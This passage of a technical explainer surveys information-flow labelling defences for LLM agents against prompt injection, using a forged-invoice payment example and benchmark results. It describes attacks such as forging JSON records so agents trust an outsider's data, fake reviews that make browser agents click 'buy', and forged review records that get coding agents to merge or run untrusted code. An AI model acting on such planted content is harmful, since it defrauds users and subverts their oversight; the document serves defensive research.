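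Most of the improvement came from adding a quarantined model, a language model without tools that processes untrusted content for the planner. When this model inspected the text, successful attacks fell to 0 of 80 for tool descriptions and 2 of 80 for returned content. But an attacker who knew the model's prompt and could see which attempts worked got 15 of 16 malicious descriptions past the inspection by moving the lure into the tool's name.

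*WebMCP-Phalanx* recommends that browsers identify individual scripts and that sites declare which of them they trust. Until then, an accurate label for such a tool would list every script on the page as a possible writer.

The experiments also illustrate why text returned by a tool needs its own label, separate from the tool's. In one attack, a tool on the first page returned instructions about a bank transfer. Removing the tool when the agent moved to another page lowered the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the text was still in the conversation history. The full framework also invalidated the labels on that text, and the rate fell to 0%.

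### Marks in the prompt and labels outside the model

A simpler option is to write the label into the text that the model reads. The software might put tags around the email to mark it as untrusted, or show the sender's address and tell the model to follow only messages from the finance director. This needs no new infrastructure, and the model can use the information flexibly. But the label and the email are then in the same sequence of tokens, and an outsider can write text that resembles the label.

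A label outside the model is a separate value that ordinary software stores alongside the text. An outsider can control the text of an email, but nothing they write there can change the label. The model does not need to see the label.

Choi and colleagues show that marks inside the prompt fail easily. Tool results usually arrive in a structured format such as JSON, which uses punctuation to separate fields and records. In the attack they call agent data injection, someone writes text in an untrusted field that looks like the end of one record and the start of another. An email body could seem to contain a second email from Acme's real address. An ordinary program would treat the whole body as one piece of text, but a language model may process it as two emails.

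They describe the effect by splitting the agent's data into a trusted part D_T and an untrusted part D_U. With *I* for the instructions, D_A for the attacker's text and ‖ for inserting text, a successful attack gives

LLM(*I*, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The model behaves almost as if the attacker's text, D_A, were part of the trusted data. In an attack with planted instructions, the model would instead treat D_A as part of the instructions, *I*. Here the agent keeps doing what the user asked, but with a false sender, author or record of earlier steps, so a defence that looks for planted instructions has little to detect.

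The researchers first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 157 cases without any agent software. The models returned the attacker's value in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on JSON data and 33.3% to 100% of attacks on web page data. The attacker's punctuation did not have to match the real format. On GPT-5.2, several inexact imitations of JSON succeeded 35.8% to 43.3% of the time, so software that neutralises only the format's exact punctuation would miss many of these attacks. Removing a broad range of characters reduced the attacks' success rate on JSON to 3.0% or less, but it also damaged legitimate text such as web links and file paths. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from over 81% to between 67.9% and 72.3%.

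They also demonstrated the attack on released products:

- **Clicks.** In Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, a product review could make the agent press the purchase button while it was only trying to read more reviews.
- **Commands.** In Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, a stranger's comment could pass for a project maintainer's, so the agent ran the stranger's command.
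- **Code changes.** In the same three coding agents, the description of a proposed change could imitate the record of a completed code review. The agent then merged the change without looking at the real code.

Asking the user for confirmation gave little protection. Claude in Chrome did not show which element it was about to click, and the coding agents' explanations for their actions relied on the forged data. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the click attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict. Choi told The Hacker News in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had not heard of any fix. The outlet found no public report of the attack being used outside research.

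### How defences performed against forged structure

The researchers tested complete agents using GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with tasks such as banking and email. They added 108 data injection attacks and compared several defences. The most thorough was CaMeL, a research system that keeps untrusted values in variables outside the planner.

| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded |
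|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Uses a model to compare actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the steps before reading untrusted data | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Adds an unpredictable code to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Uses a quarantined model to extract values | 25.0% |
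| CaMeL with policies | Also labels values and checks them before actions | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts the arguments that each tool accepts | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | Also tracks implicit flows | 0% |

Against the same model, GPT-5.2, without added defences, 935 conventional attacks with planted instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time. Training had made the model very good at ignoring instructions from untrusted sources, but not at recognising data from them. All six models in the study date from the second half of 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

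Random tags are still marks in the prompt, but they are hard to forge. They reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks only slightly, from 86.5% without any defence to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that got through added a false entry to a list, such as an extra transaction in an account history. When the agent computed a total, it included the false entry even though the entry's fields lacked the right code. Software that enforced a label outside the model could have excluded that entry before the calculation.

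CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks. That is the best evidence here for labels outside the model, though it comes from one model and 108 attacks, and a company would have to write policies for its own tools. The result probably overstates how many ordinary tasks must fail to get this protection. CaMeL's ordinary mode with policies should have caught many of the same attacks, but the researchers found a bug in it. Data was labelled correctly on arrival, but when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, the software failed to copy the untrusted label to that value, so the policies treated the attacker's data as trusted.

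## Carrying labels through tools and the model

The bug in CaMeL was a failure of label propagation, the rule that sets an output's label from the labels of its inputs. The data arrived with the right label, but the software dropped it one step later. This can happen whenever the model writes new text from what it has read, or a tool produces a result from arguments and stored data.

### The agent loop with labels

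Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES on their formal model of agents. It runs the ordinary agent loop but attaches a label to every message, tool call, argument, result and datastore item. Below, ℓ stands for a label and τ(*x*) for the current label of a stored item *x*.

When the software queries the model, the reply takes the join of the labels of everything the model received:

ℓ_reply = ℓ_history ⊔ ℓ_tools

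Here ℓ_history is the context label, the join of the labels of all messages so far, and ℓ_tools is the label of the tool descriptions. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted, so ℓ_tools usually does not change a reply's label. If an operator labelled a third party's descriptions untrusted, every reply would be untrusted from the first turn.

The rule ignores what the reply contains, so a model that has read the outsider's email and then writes only "Hello" still produces an untrusted reply. This is crude, but the usual way of following data through a program doesn't work here. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that models paraphrase, summarise and translate an attacker's text, so there may be no copied string to follow, and that the text can also influence which tool the model calls next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation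 through language models as an open problem. For now, the software has to assume that every input influenced the reply, unless it tries to estimate which ones did.

If the reply is a tool call, the software checks it against the policy and, if the policy allows the call, runs the tool *f*. It then computes a label for the result:

ℓ_result = ℓ_f ⊔ (⨆ ℓ_a for every argument *a*) ⊔ (⨆ τ(*x*) for every *x* in R(*f*))

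The large ⨆ means the join of a whole set of labels. The terms are as follows:

- ℓ_f is the label of the call itself, meaning the model's decision to use this tool now. In the simplest version of the loop, it is the label of the reply that contained the call.
- ℓ_a is the label of an argument. It usually equals ℓ_f, because the model wrote both in one reply, but it can differ if the software fills in an argument from storage.
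- R(*f*) is the set of stored items that the tool may read. For the mail search this is the mailbox, and for the registry search it is the supplier records.

The tool may also write to the datastore. If W(*f*) is the set of items it may write to, each of them gets the same label as the result:

τ(*x*) := ℓ_result for every *x* in W(*f*)

Text that an agent saves after reading an untrusted email therefore stays untrusted in storage. A tool that adds a line to a file must count that file among the items it reads. Otherwise, adding trusted text would label the whole file trusted, including any untrusted text already in it.

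Some agents write a whole plan as a short program before running any of it, and then branches need attention too. Suppose the plan is to pay the account in the registry if Acme's email is a final reminder. The account and a fixed amount could both be trusted, but the email still decides whether the payment happens. *SPA* handles this with a program-counter label, pc, which records the labels of the conditions that a step depends on. For a step that uses variables *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, with labels λ(*x*₁) to λ(*x*ₙ), the rule in the notation used here is:

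ℓ_step = pc ⊔ λ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(*x*ₙ)

The payment is then untrusted because pc is untrusted. The same rule labels the output of a quarantined model, so passing the email through a second model does not improve its label. In the ordinary loop, ℓ_f has a similar effect because the model that decides to pay has read the email.

### The Acme payment, step by step

Suppose the accounts agent receives the request "pay the October invoice from Acme". It finds the forged email, saves a summary of the invoice with the notes tool, looks up Acme in the supplier registry and tries to pay the correct account, which ends in 2207. The table shows the integrity labels, with T for trusted and U for untrusted.

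| Step | Call and arguments | Stored data the tool reads | Result | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message and user's request | – | – | – | T |
| Mail search for "Acme October invoice" | T | Mailbox: U | U | U |
| Notes tool saves the model's summary | U | None | U, and the note is also U | U |
| Registry search for "Acme" | U | Supplier records: T | U | U |
| Payment of €4,800 to 2207 | U | – | Refused, if payments require T | U |

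In the mail search, the call and its argument are trusted, and the result is untrusted only because it comes from the mailbox. In the registry search, the records are trusted, but the result is untrusted because the model wrote the query after reading the outsider's email. The rule applies even though the name happens to match the user's request.

The software therefore refuses to pay the right account, just as it would refuse to pay 9914. Searching the registry before the mailbox would help only a little. The registry result would then be trusted, but the model would still write the payment call after reading the email, and every argument in that call would take the context label. To preserve the trusted label, the software itself would have to insert the account number from storage, as systems that hide data in variables can do. The amount would be a problem whichever search came first,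 because it comes from the invoice and the user never stated it.

### Tools whose inside is out of sight

The formula for a tool's result requires R(*f*), the stored data that the tool may read. Operators often don't know this for a third party's tool, which may run on someone else's server and use sources that its description doesn't mention. Louck's rule for trusted-tool echoes works here because the software can check both of its conditions when it calls the tool. The output counts as trusted only if the tool is on the operator's list of authoritative tools and every input is trusted.

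| | Every input is trusted | Some input is untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is on the list** | Registry search for a supplier the user named: **trusted** | Registry search with terms from the email: **untrusted** |
| **Tool is not on the list** | Mail search with the user's own query: **untrusted** | Text extraction from the email: **untrusted** |

Without the condition on inputs, untrusted content that the agent gave to a listed tool could come back marked as trusted. For example, many search tools repeat the search terms above the results. If the agent searched the registry for "Acme, account ending in 9914", the reply could contain the outsider's number even if no record did, and that reply would come from the company's most reliable source.

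The list makes up for the term missing from the formula, which is the term that makes the mail search's results untrusted. By listing a tool, the operator in effect claims that everything it reads is trusted, and that claim can go out of date. If purchasing staff later let suppliers edit their own records through a web portal, someone has to remove the registry from the list. The rule also assumes that a listed tool does not mix in data from earlier calls, unlike the signed document reader that Aun and colleagues built.

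Louck tested labels that followed individual values over several turns. The agents could use a web or notes lookup, treated as untrusted, and an internal registry, treated as trusted. Without a defence, agents built on eight models fetched a poisoned value and acted on it in 61.7% of 128 episodes. With Louck's full system, which also checks each consequential action, none did.

Following individual values is more precise than giving everything the context label, but Louck acknowledges that it requires the software to know which retrieved value the model used. One of the supporting studies relied on matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. A model can also assemble an account number from several fragments in its context, and the link to their source is lost if they never pass through a tool that the software tracks. The cruder rule in FIDES avoids this problem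 by treating every reply after the email as untrusted, however the model produced it.

### Writing the email to a file and reading it back

Suppose on Monday the agent reads the forged email and saves its text to `acme.txt` with the company's own file tool, in a folder that only employees and the agent can write to. On Tuesday the user starts a new run and asks the agent to pay the invoice in `acme.txt`. The new run has an empty history, so its context label starts at T, and the outcome depends on how the software labels the file's text.

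| Labelling rule | Label of the text on Tuesday |
|---|---|
| A stored label for each file, as in FIDES | U, because Monday's write gave the file that label |
| The inputs of the call only | T, because the user supplied the file name |
| Louck's rule, with the file tool not on the list | U, along with every other file |
| Louck's rule, with the file tool on the list by mistake | T |
| A fixed declaration that the file tool's output is trusted | T |

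Wherever the label is T, the account ending in 9914 can pass a check that payments use only trusted data. The mistake would have mattered less on Monday, because the email had already made the context untrusted and reading a supposedly trusted file could not reverse that. But the file carries the text into another run, where the email has not made the context untrusted.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes that once a model has read from an untrusted source, the software should treat the model's state as contaminated and mark anything the model writes as tainted. Later reads of a marked item are untrusted, whichever tool performs them. The rule also covers scripts, configuration files and messages to other agents. Configuration files need particular care because some agents load them automatically at the start of a run.

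The case in the last row of the table can occur in a released product. Microsoft includes an experimental version of FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, a developer can declare the integrity of a tool's output once, and the declaration overrides the rule that would otherwise combine the labels of the inputs. This suits a tool that fetches web pages, whose output is untrusted even when the user typed the address. But if a developer declares a file tool's output trusted, anything the agent saved from an email will be labelled trusted when the tool reads it back.

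In the documentation's main example, the tool that reads files returns trusted content, but the tool that writes them will not run in an untrusted context. Untrusted text therefore cannot get into a file through the agent. This is simpler than keeping a label for every file, but it also prevents the agent from saving an ordinary invoice from an untrusted source.

### Where labels get lost between components

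Most tools return plain strings, so the software around the agent has to supply the label, using a default if none is declared. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the feature in May, warned that a tool without a label counted as trusted and public. The documentation now gives the default as untrusted and public, but it also states that a tool with no declared label takes the combined label of its inputs. Under that second rule, the results of a mail search with the user's own query would be labelled trusted, which contradicts the stated default. A developer who relies on either rule should test what happens, or label the tool explicitly.

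*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) uses a third value, "unknown", for results from unlabelled tools. The software keeps a list of these unresolved sources and lets the data through intermediate steps that don't depend on its label. When an action does depend on the label, a function the operator registered in advance must determine it, and the check fails if no such function exists. This avoids refusing harmless steps while an operator is still labelling tools, but the system is only as reliable as the functions that determine the labels.

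A label can also disappear between the agent and a tool server. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a way to send labels in MCP's general metadata field. The agent's software attaches labels to the call and its arguments, and the server returns labels with the result. Clients and servers that don't support labels can ignore the field and still work, so adoption can be gradual. However, a server that ignores the field returns its result without labels.

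Microsoft has released a gateway that fills in labels for such servers. For each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its output, write a function that computes the result's labels from those of the arguments, and assign a policy. The gateway so far supports selected tools on Microsoft's own workplace servers. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, also has an experimental context label, but it doesn't support all tools or any MCP servers other than GitHub's. If nobody has written a labelling function for a tool, Microsoft suggests assuming that every argument may flow into the result and labelling results from open-ended sources as untrusted. This is close to the FIDES formula if someone has classified the tool's sources correctly.

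Sub-agents cause a similar problem. A planner might ask a second agent to research a supplier online and return a short report. The planner's software can treat the sub-agent like any other tool, one that takes a trusted task and returns a string. If the software labels the report based only on the task, anything the report takes from the web comes back as trusted. The report should instead get the label that the sub-agent's context has when it finishes.

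In the agent language developed by Zhou and colleagues, an agent can use a function from an existing information-flow control library to have a sub-agent read untrusted data. The sub-agent has its own label, which becomes more restrictive as it reads. Its answer comes back as a sealed value with that label attached. The outer agent can pass the value on without reading it, so its own context label stays the same. Kravchenko and colleagues also use temporary branches of an agent to read untrusted material, and can restrict the branches' answers to a fixed set of options. A manipulated branch can still choose the wrong option, so the operator decides separately whether to trust the answer.

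Saved conversations can also lose labels. An agent may store its history, including the outsider's email, and later reload it as ordinary messages. The notes for version 1.26.0 of Microsoft's toolkit, reproduced in Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), list several fixes for this. The software now treats reloaded messages cautiously if they have no record of their origin, and rejects histories that have changed or are only partly available. These fixes suggest that earlier versions could restore some text without its proper label.

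### Label creep

Careful propagation has a drawback even when there is no attack. Suppose a user asks the accounts agent in one message to check their mail for anything urgent, pay the office rent of €3,200 to the account ending in 6630, save a note that it's paid, and tell the finance director. The company's policy requires a trusted context for payments, saved notes and messages. The only new email in the mailbox is a dentist's appointment confirmation.

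1. The mail search returns the dentist's email, and the context label changes from T to U.
2. The model proposes the rent payment, with the amount and account that the user typed. The call takes the label U, and the software refuses it.
3. The agent tries to save a note that the rent is still unpaid. The software refuses this too.
4. It tries to tell the finance director about the problem, and the software refuses the message.
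5. The user types the payment details again. The new message is trusted, but the context label is T ⊔ U = U, so the software refuses the payment a second time.

The dentist's email is unrelated to the rent, and nobody has attacked the agent. If the user had asked for the mail check last, the other three jobs would have gone through. They would also go through in a new session, but the agent would lose everything else it had learned in the old one.

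Kravchenko and colleagues show why the agent can't recover by reading something more trustworthy. In the notation used here, if a run starts with label L₀ and then reads items with labels *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, its context label is

L₀ ⊔ *a*₁ ⊔ … ⊔ *a*ₙ

Each new item can only leave this label unchanged or make it more restrictive. If the only integrity labels are T and U, one untrusted item permanently changes the label from T to U. They prove that no further reads can then satisfy a check that requires trusted data.

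Confidentiality labels creep in the same way. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails, including one from Priya that previews the quarterly sales and one from Marco. Only Alex and Priya may read the first, and only Alex and Marco may read the second, so only Alex may read anything the agent writes after seeing both. This rightly stops the agent from sending Marco the sales figures, but it would also stop a reply to him that didn't mention them.

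Deleting the untrusted email from the history does not by itself justify a trusted label, because the model's later replies, and any notes or tool calls based on them, may still reflect the email. *GIF* (2026) makes the same point about long runs, where an action can depend on an input no longer in the immediate context. To justify a trusted label, the software would also have to remove everything that came after the email, which amounts to restarting the run from that point.

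Costa and colleagues measured the downside in AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and the simple planner that puts every tool result into the history. These runs included no attacks.

| Environment | Tasks completed without policy checks | Tasks completed with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |

The policy allowed many of the travel tools to run in an untrusted context, so performance on travel tasks did not fall. The losses on other tasks depend partly on how the researchers assigned labels. For example, if any attack in the benchmark used the body of an email, they labelled the bodies of all emails untrusted. Labels based on verified senders might have blocked fewer tasks.

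A more selective planner, which keeps untrusted results out of the history where it can, still failed many banking tasks that required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Opening the file made the context untrusted, which blocked most banking actions, including scheduling a payment. Other failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the model requested a list of all channels anyway, which made the context untrusted.

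## Estimating which inputs influenced an output

Permissive propagation labels an output using only the inputs that influenced it. When every reply instead takes the join of the labels on everything the model has read, the dentist's email counts as an influence on the rent payment, although the model would almost certainly have proposed the same payment without it. Software that could reliably detect this could leave the email's label off the rent payment and still refuse a payment to the outsider's account.

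A language model keeps no record of which inputs it used. It computes each new token through a mechanism called attention, which gives every earlier token a weight that is often tiny but rarely zero. A large weight doesn't prove that a token mattered, because some tokens get large weights whatever they mean. If the model is asked which inputs it used, its answer is also generated text, which untrusted content such as an outsider's email may also influence. The model may also name the source that best supports its output instead of the one that led to it. Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from support in their survey, since a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. A more direct test is to remove an input and see whether the output changes, but covering every combination of *n* inputs means testing 2ⁿ subsets.

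### Answering again from fewer inputs

The idea of permissive propagation for language models goes back to Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. Their method starts with a prompt *x*, a set *C* of labelled documents (such as emails, web pages or the model's earlier replies) and the answer *y* that the model wrote from them. It avoids testing every subset by testing labels instead. For each label L′ less restrictive than that of the full set, it keeps the documents at or below that label:

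C_L′ = {*c* in *C* : ℓ(*c*) ⊑ L′}

With only the labels T and U, there is one smaller set to test, the trusted documents.

The software then measures how surprising *y* would be if the model had read only the smaller set. It uses perplexity, which for an answer of *n* tokens is

PPL(*y* | *x*, *C*) = (∏ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *C*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁))^(−1/*n*)

Perplexity is 1 if the model was certain of every token and rises as the answer becomes less expected. The label L′ passes if

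PPL(*y* | *x*, C_L′) − PPL(*y* | *x*, *C*) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. If a label passes, the search goes on to less restrictive ones. Finally, the software discards *y*, runs the model again on the smaller set, and returns the new answer *y*′ with the label L′.

The last step matters because perplexity averages over the whole reply, which can hide a strong influence on a few tokens. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model writes a 60-token reply proposing to pay Acme, and two of those tokens spell the account number 9914. Without the email, the model would give each of those two tokens a probability of 1 in 100 but would still be certain of the other 58. The perplexity would rise from 1 to 10,000^(1/60), or about 1.17. That increase is within the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used in their agent tests, so the method would classify the email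 as unnecessary and miss its influence on the account number, which is the one that matters here.

If the software kept the original reply and marked it trusted, the outsider's number would be marked trusted too. Regenerating the reply from the trusted documents alone prevents this, because the model could then produce 9914 only by coincidence. The narrower label is justified even if the estimate was wrong, because the model did not receive the untrusted documents. The estimate only determines whether a second attempt is likely to give a useful answer. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the label remains justified even if an untrusted document contains instructions designed to mislead the search, provided that the original labels are correct.

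An attacker can still affect which answer the software returns. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker could add distracting material that prevents the label from improving, so that useful later actions stay blocked. However, the attacker cannot insert text into the trusted answer.

The researchers tested the method on Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The test most like an agent's work used 40 short conversations in which a web, email or calendar search returned results with different labels. In 20 of them, the trusted results were enough to answer the question. With the method, the smaller model found the better label in 17 of those 20 and the larger one in 19. The abstract's figure of "more than 85%" is based on these results. When the researchers instead asked the models which documents had mattered, the smaller model found the better label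 in 9 and the larger one in 16. The regenerated answers were about as close to the reference answers as the original answers were.

The method did worse on longer texts. Of 3,465 questions about pairs of news articles, 647 had an answer that did not need the untrusted article. The smaller model found the better label for 57% of these and the larger one for 39%. Of the labels the method relaxed, 23% with the smaller model and 19% with the larger one left out an article that the answer depended on. Regenerating the answer keeps these mistakes from causing untrusted content to be labeled as trusted, but the new answer may be wrong or incomplete. None of the tests included an attacker, so the case for safety rests on the method's design alone.

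For the accounts agent, estimation is often unnecessary. If payments always require trusted data, the software can give the model only trusted documents whenever it prepares a payment. Siddiqui and colleagues make the same observation and see more benefit in estimation when nobody yet knows how an answer will be used, as with an email that people may forward later. With two labels, estimation needs a modest number of model calls, but in the worst case, where every document has its own label, that number grows exponentially with the number of documents.

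### Masking what the next step does not need

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, applied selective propagation to tool calls. They wanted to avoid both the long search and the practice of asking users to confirm every call, which teaches people to approve without reading. Their system follows these steps before the planner acts:

1. A screener reads the labelled history and marks the passages that the next step depends on.
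2. The software joins the labels of those passages to get a label for the step.
3. It masks every passage whose label is not at or below the step's label.
4. The planner proposes a tool call from what remains.
5. If the policy allows the call with that label, the software runs it. Otherwise, it asks the user.

In the rent example, the screener should mark only the user's request. The step gets the label T, the software hides the dentist's email, and the payment goes through without the user having to confirm it. For the Acme invoice, the screener should mark the outsider's email, so the step gets the label U and the user has to confirm the payment. The protection depends on the user noticing that 9914 is the wrong account, and a user expecting an invoice from Acme may well approve the payment.

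Masking serves the same purpose as regeneration. If the screener misses the Acme email, the planner does not receive it and cannot copy the account number, so the payment fails. If the screener marks too much, the user gets an unnecessary question. The protection is weaker when labels are missing, because Zhong and colleagues treat an unlabelled passage as trusted and public. An unlabelled email would therefore never be masked for integrity, whatever the screener marked.

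Two screeners estimate which passages influenced an output. One is a second language model that reads the history and lists the relevant passages. The other measures attention weights in a small open model, Phi-3-Mini, and passes statistics about each passage to a neural network trained to recognise dependencies. This network was right 81% of the time on test data. The attention-based screener needs a draft reply to analyse, so the planner has to run twice.

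The main test used GPT-4o on AgentDojo, with 629 combinations of a user's task and an attack. It did not simulate a user, and the software skipped any call that would have needed confirmation. Both versions stopped every attack that violated the policy. In one workspace case, the planted instructions were in text labelled as the user's own, so the system did not track them. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. The attention screener's results may be somewhat inflated because its network's training data also came from AgentDojo.

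Agents still struggled with the Slack tasks, completing 22% of them with the language-model screener and 33% with the attention screener. These rates are not far from the 20% that Costa and colleagues measured with a plain context label, although the two studies assigned labels differently. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read an outside website and act on what it finds. In those tasks the untrusted content does influence the action, so a more accurate screener would not help, and someone has to decide whether the influence is acceptable.

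A separate test on private data, with 37 tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking, gives a better idea of how often the system would interrupt people. Asking before every call produced an unnecessary confirmation in 29.7% of cases, compared with 8.1% for the language-model screener and 16.2% for the attention screener. In 10.8% of cases, both screeners failed to ask when they should have, and instead hid the private data and continued without it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the language-model screener raised the average time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds and roughly doubled the number of tokens.

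### Auditing a finished run

*Ghost in the Agent* presented NeuroTaint in April 2026, a system that looks for influence after the agent has finished. It reads the full log, including tool calls, memory operations and the model's written reasoning. A policy file lists the sources, which are tools whose results an attacker may control, and the sinks, which are tools whose calls have effects that matter. The system connects these events in a graph. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint stores the text's source marks with it, so a later session can recover them.

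For each call to a sink, the system first looks for content from the sources that could have reached that call. It appends a unique code to each source's text and checks whether the code appears in the call's arguments. If not, it looks for shared strings of characters, and then for similar meaning by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text means). It also compares the arguments with short passages from long documents, because a planted sentence hardly changes the overall meaning of a web page.

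If none of this finds a match, NeuroTaint tests for causal influence. It gives a language model the original history and a copy in which neutral text, such as a statement that the search found nothing, replaces the untrusted source. The model then predicts whether the agent would have made the same call. This could catch an email that persuades the accounts agent to pay Acme's genuine account a week early, even though the payment call contains nothing from the email. NeuroTaint does not rerun the agent, so the result depends on how well the model predicts its behaviour.

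The researchers also built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. An attacker's content is expected to reach or influence a sink in half of them. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model and took the majority result.

| | NeuroTaint reported a flow | NeuroTaint reported none |
|---|---|---|
| Flow present (200 scenarios) | 187 | 13 |
| No flow (200 scenarios) | 16 | 184 |

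Precision is the share of reports that were correct, 187/203 or 0.921. Recall is the share of real flows that the system found, 187/200 or 0.935. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × 0.921 × 0.935 / (0.921 + 0.935) ≈ 0.928

The published counts therefore reproduce the headline F1 score of 0.928. But F1 depends on the mix of scenarios, so the score may not carry over to real deployments. NeuroTaint wrongly reported a flow in 8% of the scenarios without one. If that rate held in a company where an attacker's content reached a sink in one run out of 100, only about one report in nine would be correct.

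Most of the false alarms came from shared topics. TaintBench has 14 scenarios in which a sink's content shares only a topic with an untrusted source, and NeuroTaint reported a flow in all of them. An accounts department would often get such false alarms, since the registry entry, the genuine invoice and the forged one are all about Acme. Most of the 13 flows that NeuroTaint missed involved content that the agent had reworded several times.

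*Ghost in the Agent* compares NeuroTaint with FIDES, which scored 0.522, but that score is little evidence of how FIDES would perform as Costa and colleagues designed it. The version tested reported nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. It also missed 23 of the 40 cases of causal influence, although a context label would mark any call made after an untrusted read. The comparison does show that a crude tracker raises many false alarms. The tested version reported a flow in 106 of the 200 scenarios that had none.

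NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 when the agent used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. This figure reflects both refusals and real misses, because TaintBench labels each scenario by its intended outcome and still counts a refused attack as a flow to be found. Opus 4.6 was more useful as a reviewer. When asked whether the action in each of the 203 reports from the main test was unsafe, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and only 8 of the 187 correct reports.

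### Tracing each argument to its source

Agent-Sentry (Sequeira et al., 2026) makes its decision before a tool call runs and looks at each argument separately. It builds on the observation that most agents do a limited range of jobs, so their legitimate calls follow recognisable patterns. The system learns these patterns from recorded runs and treats departures from them as suspicious.

To find out where each argument came from, the software adds fields to every tool's description that require the model to state the argument's source and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes these fields before the tool runs. A model that an attacker has manipulated may misreport its sources, so the software also searches earlier untrusted tool results for each value. If the model attributes the value 9914 to the user's request but the number appears in an outsider's email,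 the search reveals the contradiction. Like any text matching, the search can miss a disguised value.

The call then goes through up to three checks:

- **Pattern.** A classifier estimates the probability that the call is malicious from 17 features, such as the preceding tools and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. Below 0.33 the call runs, and at 0.66 or above the system blocks it. Calls in between go to the next check.
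- **Known values.** The system looks up sensitive arguments, such as recipients and account numbers, in a list from earlier legitimate runs. Known values from trusted sources let the call through.
- **Intent.** A language model compares the remaining calls with the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted sources. It blocks a value that comes from a command or a claim of authority, and allows one that comes from the kind of content the source normally contains.

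Existing benchmarks had too few tasks to train the classifier, so Sequeira and colleagues generated 757 new ones and thousands of rewordings. They recorded 3,299 legitimate runs and 2,081 successful attacks across seven simulated agents, then replayed the recordings through Agent-Sentry. On average, it allowed 96.4% of the legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks. The classifier made 96.1% of decisions alone, and 3.1% went to the language model. A version with hand-written pattern detectors in place of the classifier blocked 95.3% of attacks but allowed 89.3% of legitimate runs.

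Results were weaker for the GitHub and shopping agents, which often legitimately use values from issues or product listings that strangers wrote. On recordings of the original benchmark tasks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. In those tasks, every sensitive detail often comes from an untrusted file, as when a user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it. Sequeira and colleagues consider such requests less realistic than ones where the user supplies some of the details, but "pay the October invoice from Acme" is a request of this kind.

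Sequeira and colleagues say their last check will not reliably block an attack like the forged Acme invoice, which contains no command. The earlier checks might still stop the payment, since 9914 is new and comes from an untrusted source, but they would treat a genuine Acme invoice announcing a change of bank the same way.

Checking only where arguments came from can also miss an attack that supplies none of them. Suppose that after the agent has paid the rent, an email gets it to pay again. The amount and account would both come from the user's request, as they did the first time, so their sources would look normal. Agent-Sentry also checks the order of calls, so it might detect the repetition.

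### The cost of each kind of error

An estimate can miss an influence that was real or report one that wasn't. The table shows what happens next in each system.

| System | When it acts | After a missed influence | After a false influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Before anything uses the answer | The new answer lacks information it needed | The answer keeps a restrictive label, and a later check may refuse a useful action |
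| RTBAS | Before each tool call | The planner lacks information it needed | The user gets an unnecessary question |
| Agent-Sentry | Before each tool call | The attacker's call may run | The system may block a legitimate call |
| NeuroTaint | After the run | A harmful flow stays undetected | Someone investigates a harmless run |

When a system misses an influence, the output usually loses a label it should have kept, so untrusted content gains trust. The first two systems avoid this by removing the overlooked input before the model writes the output that counts. Agent-Sentry leaves the input in place, so its protection depends on how accurate its classification is. NeuroTaint cannot undo a payment, but its reports could help a company trace what else a forged email had affected or correct a policy that let it through.

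The published error rates don't show which system estimates influence best, because each team used different tasks and counted different things. Wang and colleagues also point out that the papers on NeuroTaint and Agent-Sentry had not been peer-reviewed, and they advise more caution about this area than about better-established research on citing sources.

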